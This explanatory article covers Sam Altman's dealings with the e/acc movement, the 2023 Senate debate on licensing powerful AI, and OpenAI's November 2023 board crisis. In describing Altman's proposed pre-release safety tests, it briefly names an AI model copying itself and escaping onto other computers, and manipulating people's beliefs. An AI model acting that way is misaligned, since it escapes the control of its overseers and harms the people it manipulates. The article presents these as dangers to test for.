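# Sam Altman and effective accelerationism (e/acc): their public exchanges and disagreements

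## What e/acc is, and what Altman said to it on Twitter

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that wants technology, and artificial intelligence above all, to advance as fast as possible. It began in May 2022 on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). Its followers oppose regulating AI and use two derogatory words for people who disagree, "decel" for someone who wants AI slowed and "doomer" for someone who fears it will cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He has built and released AI quickly while also warning of its dangers and asking governments for rules, so people inside and outside e/acc have argued over whether he is one of them. The only traceable evidence from his Twitter account is one short reply to an e/acc account and one tweet praising optimism about technology.

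### Origins

The pseudonymous accounts Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular (also called "swarthy") and creatine_cycle started e/acc. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, records the first messages in its entry *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. On 31 May 2022 creatine_cycle announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and zestular replied with the name. A day later Beff Jezos wrote that e/acc is what you get when machine-learning engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" gatekeeping AI.

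The name is a play on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of that movement works on catastrophic risk from AI. The founders said as much in early 2023 in a live audio conversation on Twitter, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Beff Jezos recalled that EA was popular "and we decided to troll them a bit", and bayeslord spoke of putting "a joke label" on beliefs that many people already held. The second half of the name comes from an older accelerationism associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote that capitalism and AI would speed each other up until nobody could contain them.

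Beff Jezos hid his real name for a year and a half. In *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, published on 1 December 2023, Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White (2023) identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer who had founded an AI hardware company, Extropic. Forbes matched details he had accidentally revealed through the account to Verdon's public record. A forensic analyst then compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon, and estimated that the speaker was nearly three million times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Verdon confirmed that he was Beff Jezos.

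### What e/acc claims

The first e/acc essay, a numbered list that zestular published on 31 May 2022, says that technology and markets are gaining power together, that "This force cannot be stopped", and that trying to stall it also has dangers. A few lines later, it says in capitals that humans can affect how the change arrives. These claims fit together awkwardly, since a force that nobody can stop hardly needs a movement to defend it. Six weeks later, Beff Jezos offered a way to reconcile them in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He wrote that over-regulation "slows down progress", which gives the movement something to oppose even if nobody can halt progress altogether.

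The *Notes* try to derive the rest from physics and biology. On this account, matter with energy flowing through it tends to settle into forms that capture more of that energy and turn it into disorder. Life is one such form. Intelligence speeds this up by finding new resources, and capitalism counts as a kind of intelligence because competition moves resources towards whoever uses them well. Beff Jezos then borrows the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If every company builds the same thing in the same way, competition cannot select the better ones. The *Notes* argue that regulation slows adaptation by making companies more alike, and that regulators see only part of a complicated economy and rely on models too simple for it. The *Notes* therefore conclude that governments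 should let the free market find out what a new technology is good for.

Fisher was writing about living populations, and Beff Jezos himself extended the idea to companies, cultures and products. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both e/acc and EA, raises two further objections in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. The physics rests on a speculative theory by Jeremy England of MIT, which Verdon treats as established. And even if the universe does favour energy-hungry civilisations, it does not follow that people ought to build one. The second objection is stronger, because a market can become very good at selecting for something that harms the people in it. Higher variance can also bring worse outcomes as well as better ones, as Beff Jezos partly conceded in the 2023 conversation when he said, "There's more potential for downside, sure". He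 answered that the upside grows as well. The *Notes* go further than many supporters would, stating that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist there and expects minds to leave biology behind as they spread to the stars.

The founders don't oppose safety research as such. *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay by Nadia Asparouhova in *The New Atlantis*, quotes bayeslord calling reliability engineering "valuable work". The founders object to policy guided by fear and to top-down control by governments or large companies. They therefore favor open-source AI and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Torres, e/acc holds that if somebody builds a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work, the best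 protection is a thousand good AGIs. A licensing rule, under which developers need government permission to build or release AI above a set capability, would leave fewer good ones. Many in e/acc also suspect that such rules are regulatory capture, meaning that established firms shape them to keep competitors out.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of two well-known investors who gave the movement much of its standing. He joined the 2023 conversation and described himself as "an un-ironic accelerationist", though he was unsure whether he qualified as a full effective one. He argued that economic stagnation since the 1970s had turned politics into a zero-sum fight, and that the remedy was to accelerate as hard as possible. Beff Jezos agreed that this was e/acc, saying "Nailed it." Andreessen later put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, and his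 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints".

Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator (a post Altman once held), also added the label. *Effective Accelerationism*, by the blogger Xenogothic (2023), reproduces a tweet in which Tan called the movement nonpartisan and devoted to "human abundance", with technological optimism at its core. This is much milder than wanting machine minds to replace biological ones. A person could join e/acc wanting little more than faster economic growth, which is relevant to whether Altman ever joined.

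### The reply to Beff Jezos

In 2015 Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman set up OpenAI, a nonprofit that was meant to make AI safe. By 2022 it was selling products and moving quickly, and it released ChatGPT that November. Around that time Altman replied "you cannot outaccelerate me" to a tweet by Beff Jezos.

Two journalists quoted the reply in December 2023. Julia Steinberg of The Free Press dated it to 2022 and printed it as above. Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, a column for The New York Times, hyphenated "out-accelerate", gave no date and called it a joke. Neither quotes the tweet that Altman was answering. Without it, readers can't tell whether he was responding to a taunt about OpenAI's slowness or a general call for speed, which would change the meaning of his reply.

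The year is also slightly uncertain. The explicit date in The Free Press is better evidence than the order of Roose's account, which could suggest 2023 because he mentions the reply after describing how Andreessen and other "tech luminaries" took up e/acc. His paragraph lists supporters and isn't chronological. If The Free Press is right, and if the exchange came after e/acc had its name, Altman wrote the reply between June and December 2022. The movement was small then. Its late-night audio conversations had begun with fewer than ten listeners, and drew as many as 10,000 by the end of 2023.

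Other exchanges may have taken place. Baker-White wrote that Altman "has jokingly sparred" with Beff Jezos, which could describe a longer exchange or only this reply. Neither Roose nor The Free Press quotes a second message from Altman to an e/acc account. Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI, designed the e/acc logo, an exponential curve, but that isn't evidence of Altman's own views or involvement.

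### The tweet about techno-optimism

The other piece of evidence is a tweet quoted in *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI's Sam Altman*, which the London business paper City AM published in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired him. In the tweet, which City AM dates to 2022, Altman wrote: "Techno-optimism is the only good solution to our current problems." He added that, unfortunately, voicing optimism about the future had become "a radical act". City AM treats techno-optimism and e/acc as two names for one movement, and reads the tweet as "a coded jibe" at decels.

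At least the first sentence of the quotation is accurate. The same words appear in HOLO's *Tech Entrepreneur Anil Dash Takes Down OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Techno-Optimism*, an item of 4 February 2023 about Dash's rebuttal. The date of the tweet is harder to establish. The media scholar Dave Karpf says Altman tweeted "in February" that the answer to climate change lies in breakthroughs in cheap, clean energy, and presented techno-optimism as the cure for doomerism. If these tweets belong together and City AM has the year right, Altman was writing three months before e/acc existed and cannot have been endorsing it. If Dash was responding to a recent tweet, it dates from early 2023 and City AM has the year wrong.

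Whatever the tweet's date, its wording does not support City AM's reading. Altman mentions neither AI nor regulation. Karpf places Altman's optimism in an argument about energy and climate, where a doomer is someone who thinks it is already too late. Dash took the tweet as a slight on critics of the technology industry in general. City AM's own examples of decels do not fit well either. It puts Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in the pro-regulation camp, but a few paragraphs later describes him holding off on AI rules for the sake of innovation.

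Techno-optimism and e/acc are also different things. Techno-optimism is the view that technology solves most human problems, and plenty of people who hold it also want AI controlled. One is the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) quotes his response to Andreessen's manifesto, in which he wrote "I am a techno-optimist, too," before arguing that optimists should recognise the risks and work on them. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI in November 2023, is even harder to square with City AM's account. Torres quotes him as a techno-optimist who thinks human-level AI could be catastrophically dangerous and is "basically e/acc" about everything else.

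City AM's mistake was partly understandable. By the autumn of 2023 Andreessen had used "techno-optimist" in the title of a manifesto that honoured e/acc's founders, and his profile included both labels. Jones compared the manifesto with what Altman said at a conference the day after it appeared, and found that the two men often agreed in substance. Both thought humanity needed abundant intelligence and energy, and both doubted that a universal basic income would be enough. Neither wanted safety work to delay the release of new technology, though Andreessen called trust and safety measures the "enemy", while Altman said only that safety has to be learned from public use as well as in the laboratory. Altman therefore shared the optimism from which e/acc starts, but nothing in the tweet suggests that he shared its view of government.

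### Banter, boast or allegiance

The best-supported reading is that the exchange was banter. Roose and Baker-White both took it as a joke, and the Beff Jezos account invited jokes. Its name is a spoonerism of Jeff Bezos, and its owner has admitted that his announcement of e/acc was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly message. People who replied to the account were seldom serious.

Altman's joke was also a boast. He ran a company building some of the most capable AI in the world, and he was replying to an anonymous enthusiast who wrote about acceleration. Taken literally, he was claiming to be faster. The Free Press read the reply as a sign that Altman "reveled" in the arrival of powerful AI while others worried. But four words are weak evidence of OpenAI's policy. They show that Altman did not mind being thought of as fast, at least by that audience and in that year.

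The evidence is weakest for reading Altman's reply as a declaration of allegiance to e/acc. He does assume that accelerating is something to be good at, which no committed decel would do. But he presents himself as Beff Jezos's rival in a race, and he doesn't mention the faith in markets over governments, the hostility to rules or the physics that separate e/acc from ordinary ambition. Anyone who wanted to declare for e/acc in those years could easily do so by adding "e/acc" to a profile, as Andreessen and Tan did. The Free Press quotes the reply and describes Altman as the movement's poster boy, but states in the same article that he "does not call himself e/acc". Torres thought him "not a full-blown accelerationist" because he had argued for government regulation of AGI, as he did before the US Senate in 2023.

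The founders had reasons to keep their distance from OpenAI. In the 2023 conversation, Beff Jezos warned about what would happen if doomers controlled the channels people get information from, and he named ChatGPT as one. Later that year, Verdon told Baker-White that people had to keep AI from ending up "in the hands of a single company". He didn't name a company there, but OpenAI was the obvious candidate.

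## Should powerful AI be licensed? Altman and e/acc in 2023

Altman and e/acc disagreed most clearly about licensing. On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider licences for the most powerful AI models. The founders of e/acc had rejected that idea two months earlier, in audio conversations on Twitter. They expected licences to leave a few large companies, and the officials who supervised them, in control of AI.

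### What Altman proposed

Altman gave the fullest version of his plan when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he asked for three things. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

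Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the computing power used to train a model. He preferred to draw the line by what a model can do, which is harder to measure but closer to the danger. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and one that could help create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source developers working below the line would come under a different framework. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other leaders. But smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", he said, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

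Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for systems approaching AGI, which might take a long time to arrive. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4, its newest model at the time, without one.

Altman also defended releasing AI quickly despite his worries about it. He told Senator Chris Coons that OpenAI released its systems while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect" so that people and institutions could find their limits and work out what rules they needed. He thought that building something very powerful in secret and releasing it to the whole world at once "would not go well". On this view, early release is a safety measure, provided that each model meets a standard first. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it. Altman rejected the six-month pause on training more powerful models that thousands of people had called for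 in an open letter that spring. He wanted to use audits and safety standards to determine when a company should stop, and expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to.

This reconciles caution with releasing products early, but not with releasing them to everyone. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, pointed out that a company could try a system on a million or ten million people before offering it to a hundred million. The company would learn much the same and could withdraw the system sooner if something went wrong.

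### The case against licences

Licences were meant to prevent a catastrophe that the founders of e/acc thought very unlikely. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), a rough transcript of their conversation with the musician Grimes on 12 March, Beff Jezos recalled that physicists building the atomic bomb had worried that it might set the sky on fire. "They did the math," he said, whereas people who feared AI were only stringing together words about a plausible future. The comparison is awkward for e/acc, since the physicists understood the reactions well enough to do the calculation, and nobody has a comparable equation for the behaviour of an AI more capable than any yet built. The physicists also did the calculation before exploding the bomb, which is closer to Altman's tests before release than to relying on the market to reveal any danger.

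A better argument came from bayeslord, who called it "alpha dissipation" in the diyhpl.us transcript of the founders' conversation with Andreessen. If a few companies keep very powerful models on their own servers while everyone else has weak tools, anyone who steals or rebuilds such a model has a large advantage over a society that has never had to deal with one. If the same abilities spread widely as they appear, people everywhere can adapt and build defences, which no central body could do for them.

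This is close to what Altman told Coons. Both men wanted society to adapt by using AI early, but they differed over who should keep control of it. OpenAI's customers reach its models through the company's servers, so OpenAI can add safeguards or cut off a user. Developers of open-weight models give up that power, which e/acc favored because whoever holds it can also abuse it.

Grimes objected that adaptation may come too late. She said a year had passed between the leak of her home address and the arrival of someone who wanted to kill her, so a lack of harm in the first days after a leak proves little. Her objection is strongest for biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and defenders may need months to make a vaccine. But bayeslord's argument is more convincing for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix with the same tools. His argument also depended on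 powerful AI becoming cheap enough to spread. He admitted that control would become more centralised over the following years if progress required much more computing power.

E/acc's founders feared central control more than AI itself. Bayeslord said e/acc originated partly in response to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he loosely summarised as a proposal for world government, predictive policing and surveillance of everyone. Bostrom argued that such powers might be necessary if a future invention made mass destruction easy. Bayeslord worried that governments would use fear of AI to justify them. He called licences for training models a "massive risk", partly because so few factories make advanced chips that a government could control AI by controlling those factories. Beff Jezos imagined the chipmaker Nvidia selling only to "priesthood approved orgs".

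Critics suspected that the two sides meant different things by catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could kill everyone, argued in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) that Beff Jezos would accept human extinction if more intelligent machines took over. He estimated that only about 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles shared that view. Some readers disputed his account, and one passed on a friend's description of e/acc as "alignment by default", the belief that markets would steer AI away from killing people because killing them would destroy so much value. Beff Jezos himself told Grimes that he wanted "AIs that work for humans". If he meant that, he needed markets to produce such AIs, and Altman was asking for tests because he didn't trust markets to do that on their own.

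### Would licences protect OpenAI?

The regulatory capture argument does not depend on AI being safe. Beff Jezos told Grimes that large companies were taking over a well-meaning safety movement to limit competition. Andreessen made a similar argument that summer by comparing AI regulation to Prohibition, when "Baptists" who sincerely thought alcohol was evil campaigned for a ban that made "Bootleggers" rich (Fortune, 2023). In his comparison, the people who fear an AI catastrophe are the Baptists and the large companies are the Bootleggers. The result, he argued, would be "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (Fudzilla, 2023).

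The argument is that licensing favours large companies. Getting a licence takes money and time, because a developer has to run tests, pay auditors and lawyers, and wait for a decision. Much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the company. If it were $20 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on licensing, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. Some startups would never begin, and investors would put less money into the rest. The agency would also need experts, most of whom work for the companies it regulates, so its standards would come to resemble what those companies already do. New requirements would then add much less to their costs than to their challengers'.

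The hearing offered some support for the point about expertise. Altman said he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and offered to recommend people to run the agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, warned that companies would run "circles around" an agency without its own scientific expertise. Senator Josh Hawley said industries usually end up controlling their regulators, and he preferred to let people sue AI companies for harm.

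Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus said that Altman's fears seemed genuine in person. Both statements count against the idea that Altman was a Bootlegger. But a sincere proposal can still protect the company that makes it, and OpenAI had investors and competitors whether or not he owned equity.

Altman's proposed exemptions are a better reply. If the threshold was above every model of 2023, frontier companies, probably including OpenAI, would be the first to need a licence, and a startup building a modest chatbot wouldn't need one. Training a frontier model already took enormous resources that few companies had, so a licence might add little to the difficulty of competing. Not every large company wanted the plan, either. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating risky uses of AI through existing agencies, and told Senator Lindsey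 Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. Her testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company trying to catch up with OpenAI has its own reasons to dislike licences.

The exemptions work less well over time because they protect small models, not small companies. A startup that wants to compete with OpenAI has to build equally capable models, so it would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. It could reach that point without being rich. Suppose a model at the threshold costs $100 million to train, and better methods halve that cost every year. Five years later, a startup could train an equally capable model for about $3 million, and under a capability threshold it would face the same tests and audits as OpenAI. A fixed compute threshold would exempt the startup, but it would also exempt a dangerous model. Altman told Ossoff that the compute threshold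 would have to change as algorithms became more efficient, but lowering it would bring in the small developers he wanted to leave alone.

A company that loses its licence can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. An agency that wanted to be able to withdraw licences would probably refuse to license open-weight models above the threshold. Altman's promise to protect open source therefore covered only models too weak to need a licence, but e/acc wanted the strongest ones open as well.

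So a capability threshold would not reliably spare startups as they grew. Lawmakers could soften the effect by paying for the tests, charging fees in proportion to revenue and setting deadlines for decisions, but Altman proposed none of this at the hearing. Whether the remaining barrier is worth having depends on how dangerous the models above the threshold are. If a model can help someone make a new pathogen, it's just as dangerous when a startup builds it, and exempting startups would be reckless. If the danger is imaginary, as Beff Jezos thought, the licence protects only incumbents. The capture argument is a good reason to design a licence carefully, but it is a reason to reject licensing altogether only if e/acc is also right about the risk.

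Altman also acknowledged to Welch that an agency might slow American companies and let China get ahead. By May 2025 that concern had become central to his message to the Senate, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### The manifesto and the conference

Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. He had already proposed a plan for AI, which The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarised: large companies and startups should both build AI as aggressively as they could, open-source AI should spread freely, and governments should not let the large companies shelter behind safety rules. The manifesto turned this plan into a statement of belief. Fortune (2023) found only one mention of regulation in it, in a line that named "corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" as the enemy. Andreessen argued that free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralised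 systems have no need to look after individuals.

Altman spoke the next day at WSJ Tech Live, a conference in Laguna Beach, California. He said AGI would let humanity "solve all sorts of problems", and predicted that in ten years people would wonder how anyone could not have wanted it. Jones found both men optimistic, but they differed on policy. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and was therefore "a form of murder", a belief that is hard to reconcile with a licence that holds back a model until it passes its tests. Altman believed in learning from public use, but he had told the Senate that testing should come first, so his view is compatible with such a licence. Jones reports that Altman was asked about regulation at the conference but quotes no answer on licences, so the event is poor evidence of whether he had changed his mind since May.

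### "Keep AI Open"

Three weeks later, on 6 November, e/acc held a party called "Keep AI Open" a few hours after OpenAI's first developer conference. Hundreds of people filled a three-storey San Francisco nightclub. The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party* (2023) calls it the conference's "unofficial official" afterparty. Roose, who considered it e/acc's coming-out party, saw a banner reading "Accelerate or Die" and a neural network diagram above the words "Come and Take It".

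That second slogan comes from the Texas Revolution, when settlers put it on a flag beside a picture of the cannon that Mexican troops had come to collect. American gun owners now use it against gun control. With a neural network in place of the cannon, the slogan means that citizens should own AI and the state should not confiscate it, so it is an argument against a licence that an agency can withdraw. The party took place on the night of OpenAI's conference, and the demand for open AI in the party's name was a criticism of the company as well as of the government, because OpenAI had stopped publishing the weights of its best models.

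Stereogum reports that Grimes, the DJ, told the crowd, "I disagree with the sentiment of this party", and said people needed to find safer ways to handle AI. In March she had warned the founders that their talk of an unstoppable train was frightening people into demanding regulation, and said she had begged a powerful lobbyist not to pursue regulation.

### What e/acc thought of Altman

No dated post by Beff Jezos or bayeslord about Altman himself can be traced from before 17 November 2023, the day OpenAI's board fired him. e/acc's view of him in this period can therefore only be inferred from the movement's general position and from what people in its conversations said about OpenAI.

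Those remarks were mostly unfriendly. Beff Jezos said in March that OpenAI wanted "top-down design" of AI and that the wider community of developers would beat it. He expected the company to follow Netflix, attracting users with low prices and then raising them or letting quality slip. Amjad Masad, who ran the coding company Replit and often joined the founders' conversations, said AI companies would use safety to "pull the ladder up" behind them. As an example, he said OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of possible misuse. The company later released it without the harm it had feared, and Masad thought such caution had set developers back three years. They said all this before Altman asked the Senate for licences, a request that must have confirmed their suspicions. They may still have liked Altman, who had joked "you cannot outaccelerate me", since he was building the technology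 they wanted faster than almost anyone.

Criticism of Altman by name came from outside the movement. Econlib, a free-market economics website, argued that OpenAI had an incentive to limit new competitors "by government fiat" instead of by improving ChatGPT. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* objected more narrowly that his licensing proposal "isn't ready for prime time". Neither shows what e/acc thought, though Econlib's argument closely resembles Andreessen's.

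In November, Altman still defended early release, telling an interviewer "You gotta deploy", as The Free Press reported. But when the *Hard Fork* podcast asked him about accelerationism that month, he resisted the label and said he wanted AI to advance safely, according to Shortform's *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman*. Global Player's *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman* dates the conversation to two days before the board fired him.

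## How e/acc saw Altman after his firing and return in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and took him back on 22 November, after nearly all the company's employees had threatened to leave. The best-known e/acc accounts blamed effective altruists for the firing and sided against the board. But they were not admirers of Altman, and within weeks Verdon was warning about the power of a dominant OpenAI. Testimony from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they misread the firing and that the directors acted mainly because they had stopped trusting Altman.

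### The reaction on Twitter

Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman: Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a security think tank; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples.

People in e/acc blamed "doomers" for the firing. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that the AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo" eight hours after it happened. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that Saturday afternoon. He also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the head of General Fabrication, Lichtenberg (2023) reports in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Parlmer told "doomer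 people" that "you shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that polite company would now shun them.

Beff Jezos replied to Parlmer, "This was always their plan," and described the plan as "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He thought effective altruists had used their one chance and that nobody would trust them again. He advised others, "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". His reply attacked EA but did not praise Altman. In Lichtenberg's account, the plainest call for Altman's return came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Musk, who wanted founders and investors to replace the board and wanted the nonprofit to become an ordinary company.

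### Why e/acc took his side

Altman had asked the Senate for AI licensing six months earlier, and e/acc's founders already suspected large AI companies of using safety to shut out competitors. He had done nothing since to ease that suspicion, but he now had opponents whom e/acc disliked far more. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker closely associated with EA, and The Free Press counted two EA supporters among the directors who fired him. Verdon has repeatedly called EA a "death cult", according to Dodds. Anyone who believed that would have worried more about a board that might stop OpenAI from building powerful AI at all than about a licensing proposal.

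E/acc's belief in competition gave followers another reason to defend OpenAI, because the company's collapse would have removed one of the strongest AI developers. They could defend it even if they disliked its closed models and Altman's politics.

### Did accelerationists defeat the safety advocates?

Many people saw Altman's return as a victory for acceleration. In this view, as Torres described it in Truthdig, Altman leaned accelerationist, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley leaned towards EA. Those three lost their board seats, and Altman got his job back. Some effective altruists feared that the affair would hurt their movement as badly as the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of their donor Sam Bankman-Fried.

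There is some evidence for this view. Two days after the firing, Lichtenberg wrote that several press reports traced it to worries about the dangers of AI. In October, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. After the firing, when executives warned the board that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman came back, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed both events under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also records him saying that the directors briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive of it. He was "very unhappy about it", and the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

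Toner's remark suggests that she put the mission ahead of OpenAI's survival. But she made it after the firing, and the merger talks also came afterwards, when the board needed someone to run the company, so neither is good evidence of why the directors fired Altman.

Before the firing, Sutskever set out his reasons in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, most likely at D'Angelo's request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it became feasible only after several directors friendly to Altman had left the board.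 At the trial in May 2026, he said he and Murati had discussed it "for a long time", Reuters reported.

Beff Jezos was right that somebody had wanted Altman removed for a long time, but that person was Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who objected to how Altman treated people. The directors were not a united EA faction. Sutskever considered Toner's article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and at one point he had supported removing her. Two directors sympathetic to EA could not have dismissed anyone without him and D'Angelo.

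Toner gave a similar account of the board's reasons. In video testimony at the trial, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A person familiar with the board's thinking had already told Dodds that existential risk played little role, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was centralising power and escaping their supervision. Shear, whom they hired as interim chief executive, also denied that they had fired Altman over a disagreement about safety.

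The directors who testified had good reason to offer a more ordinary explanation, because critics had accused them of wrecking a company for an ideology. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's stories without checking them with the other people involved, and that the board had rushed. Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest, and in March 2024 a law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". But Sutskever wrote the memo before the firing, so he can't have invented its complaints afterwards to justify it. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, so he had little reason to damage its chief executive.

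Safety did matter, though less directly than e/acc supposed. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, should go before a safety review board. He later conceded that he knew of this only second-hand. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes him as calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". The directors were supposed to oversee a company building a technology it considered dangerous, and they relied on its chief executive for information. If they could not believe him, they had a safety problem even if they were content with OpenAI's speed. That is different from firing him to slow AI down, which neither the memo nor Toner's testimony gives as the purpose.

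Altman also made concessions in the settlement, so it was not a one-sided victory for accelerationists. D'Angelo, who had helped to fire him, kept his board seat. Altman returned without one, agreed to the investigation and rejoined the board only in March 2024. Employees, Microsoft and investors forced his return, and all of them had money or jobs at stake whatever they thought of e/acc. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that "competitive pressures and racing dynamics" best explain such events, and that ideologies "don't really matter that much". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls it a trap to frame the debate over AI as effective altruists against effective accelerationists, because many people who want AI developed responsibly belong to neither camp.

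### The "poster boy" and the 770 employees

In December 2023 The Free Press called Altman the "poster boy" for e/acc because he had turned OpenAI towards commercial products and pushed relentlessly for growth. The phrase is the reporter's own, and she quotes nobody in e/acc who uses it. It fits the week in which e/acc accounts attacked the people who had fired him, in the sense that a movement can adopt someone as a symbol without their agreement. But it is a poor guide to his opinions, since many chief executives pursue commercial products and growth without belonging to a movement.

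She also reported, citing only one unnamed source, that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". In fact, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter. More importantly, it is hard to see how one person could know what more than 700 people believed, and the article cites no survey. It does quote Justin Murphy, a writer and self-described accelerationist, who said Altman had been aggressive about "filtering out people who were not aligned with him". Even if Murphy was right, employees who agreed with Altman did not necessarily agree with e/acc, a label Altman had resisted in an interview two days before he was fired.

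Sutskever is the clearest counterexample. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, yet he signed the letter. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he did so to save the company. In his deposition he said he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", so he evidently did not think hundreds of them were committed accelerationists.

Employees had several other reasons to sign. The firing endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and anyone who owned part of the company stood to lose money if the sale fell through. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without saying what he had concealed, so the staff had little reason to accept the damage. Threatening to leave was also fairly safe. Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman for a new research team, and Brockman says in an interview on fs.blog that a backup company, "Phoenix", was planned at Altman's house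 the morning after the firing. Employees who followed Altman could hope to keep the same colleagues and do much the same work.

Employees were also under pressure to sign. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, those who refused would have stood out. Some signatories surely sympathised with e/acc, but an employee who wanted strict regulation of AI could have signed for any of these reasons.

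### What Verdon said afterwards

Verdon discussed the affair on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, soon after Forbes had identified him as Beff Jezos. "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology," he said, referring to the belief that AI should slow down (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He thought the loss would have caused "huge damage to the AI ecosystem". He did not mention Altman by name, but was troubled that "a couple board members" had enough power to bring down the organisation.

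Verdon explained the danger of centralised control with an idea from quantum computing, his former field. Stray radiation can flip a quantum bit, so engineers spread each piece of information over many bits to keep damage to one from destroying it. Verdon wanted control of AI spread over many organisations for the same reason, since people "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". By that standard, OpenAI was a problem even with Altman back in charge, because a company whose collapse would do so much damage is a weak point. Verdon came close to saying so when he said OpenAI's power as market leader had made it "a target for those that want to co-opt it". He accepted that some leaders in big tech were good people, but thought centralised power was dangerous even in their hands.

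He was less careful when he said that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI". Toner and McCauley had already left the board, and even before the firing they held only two of its six seats.

Verdon repeated earlier objections to OpenAI in the same conversation. He credited Musk with seeing the danger of "OpenAI cornering the market" and gaining a monopoly over the cultural assumptions in language models, which could then shape what people believe. He still proposed open source and "truly open AI" as the remedy, perhaps a dig at the company's name.

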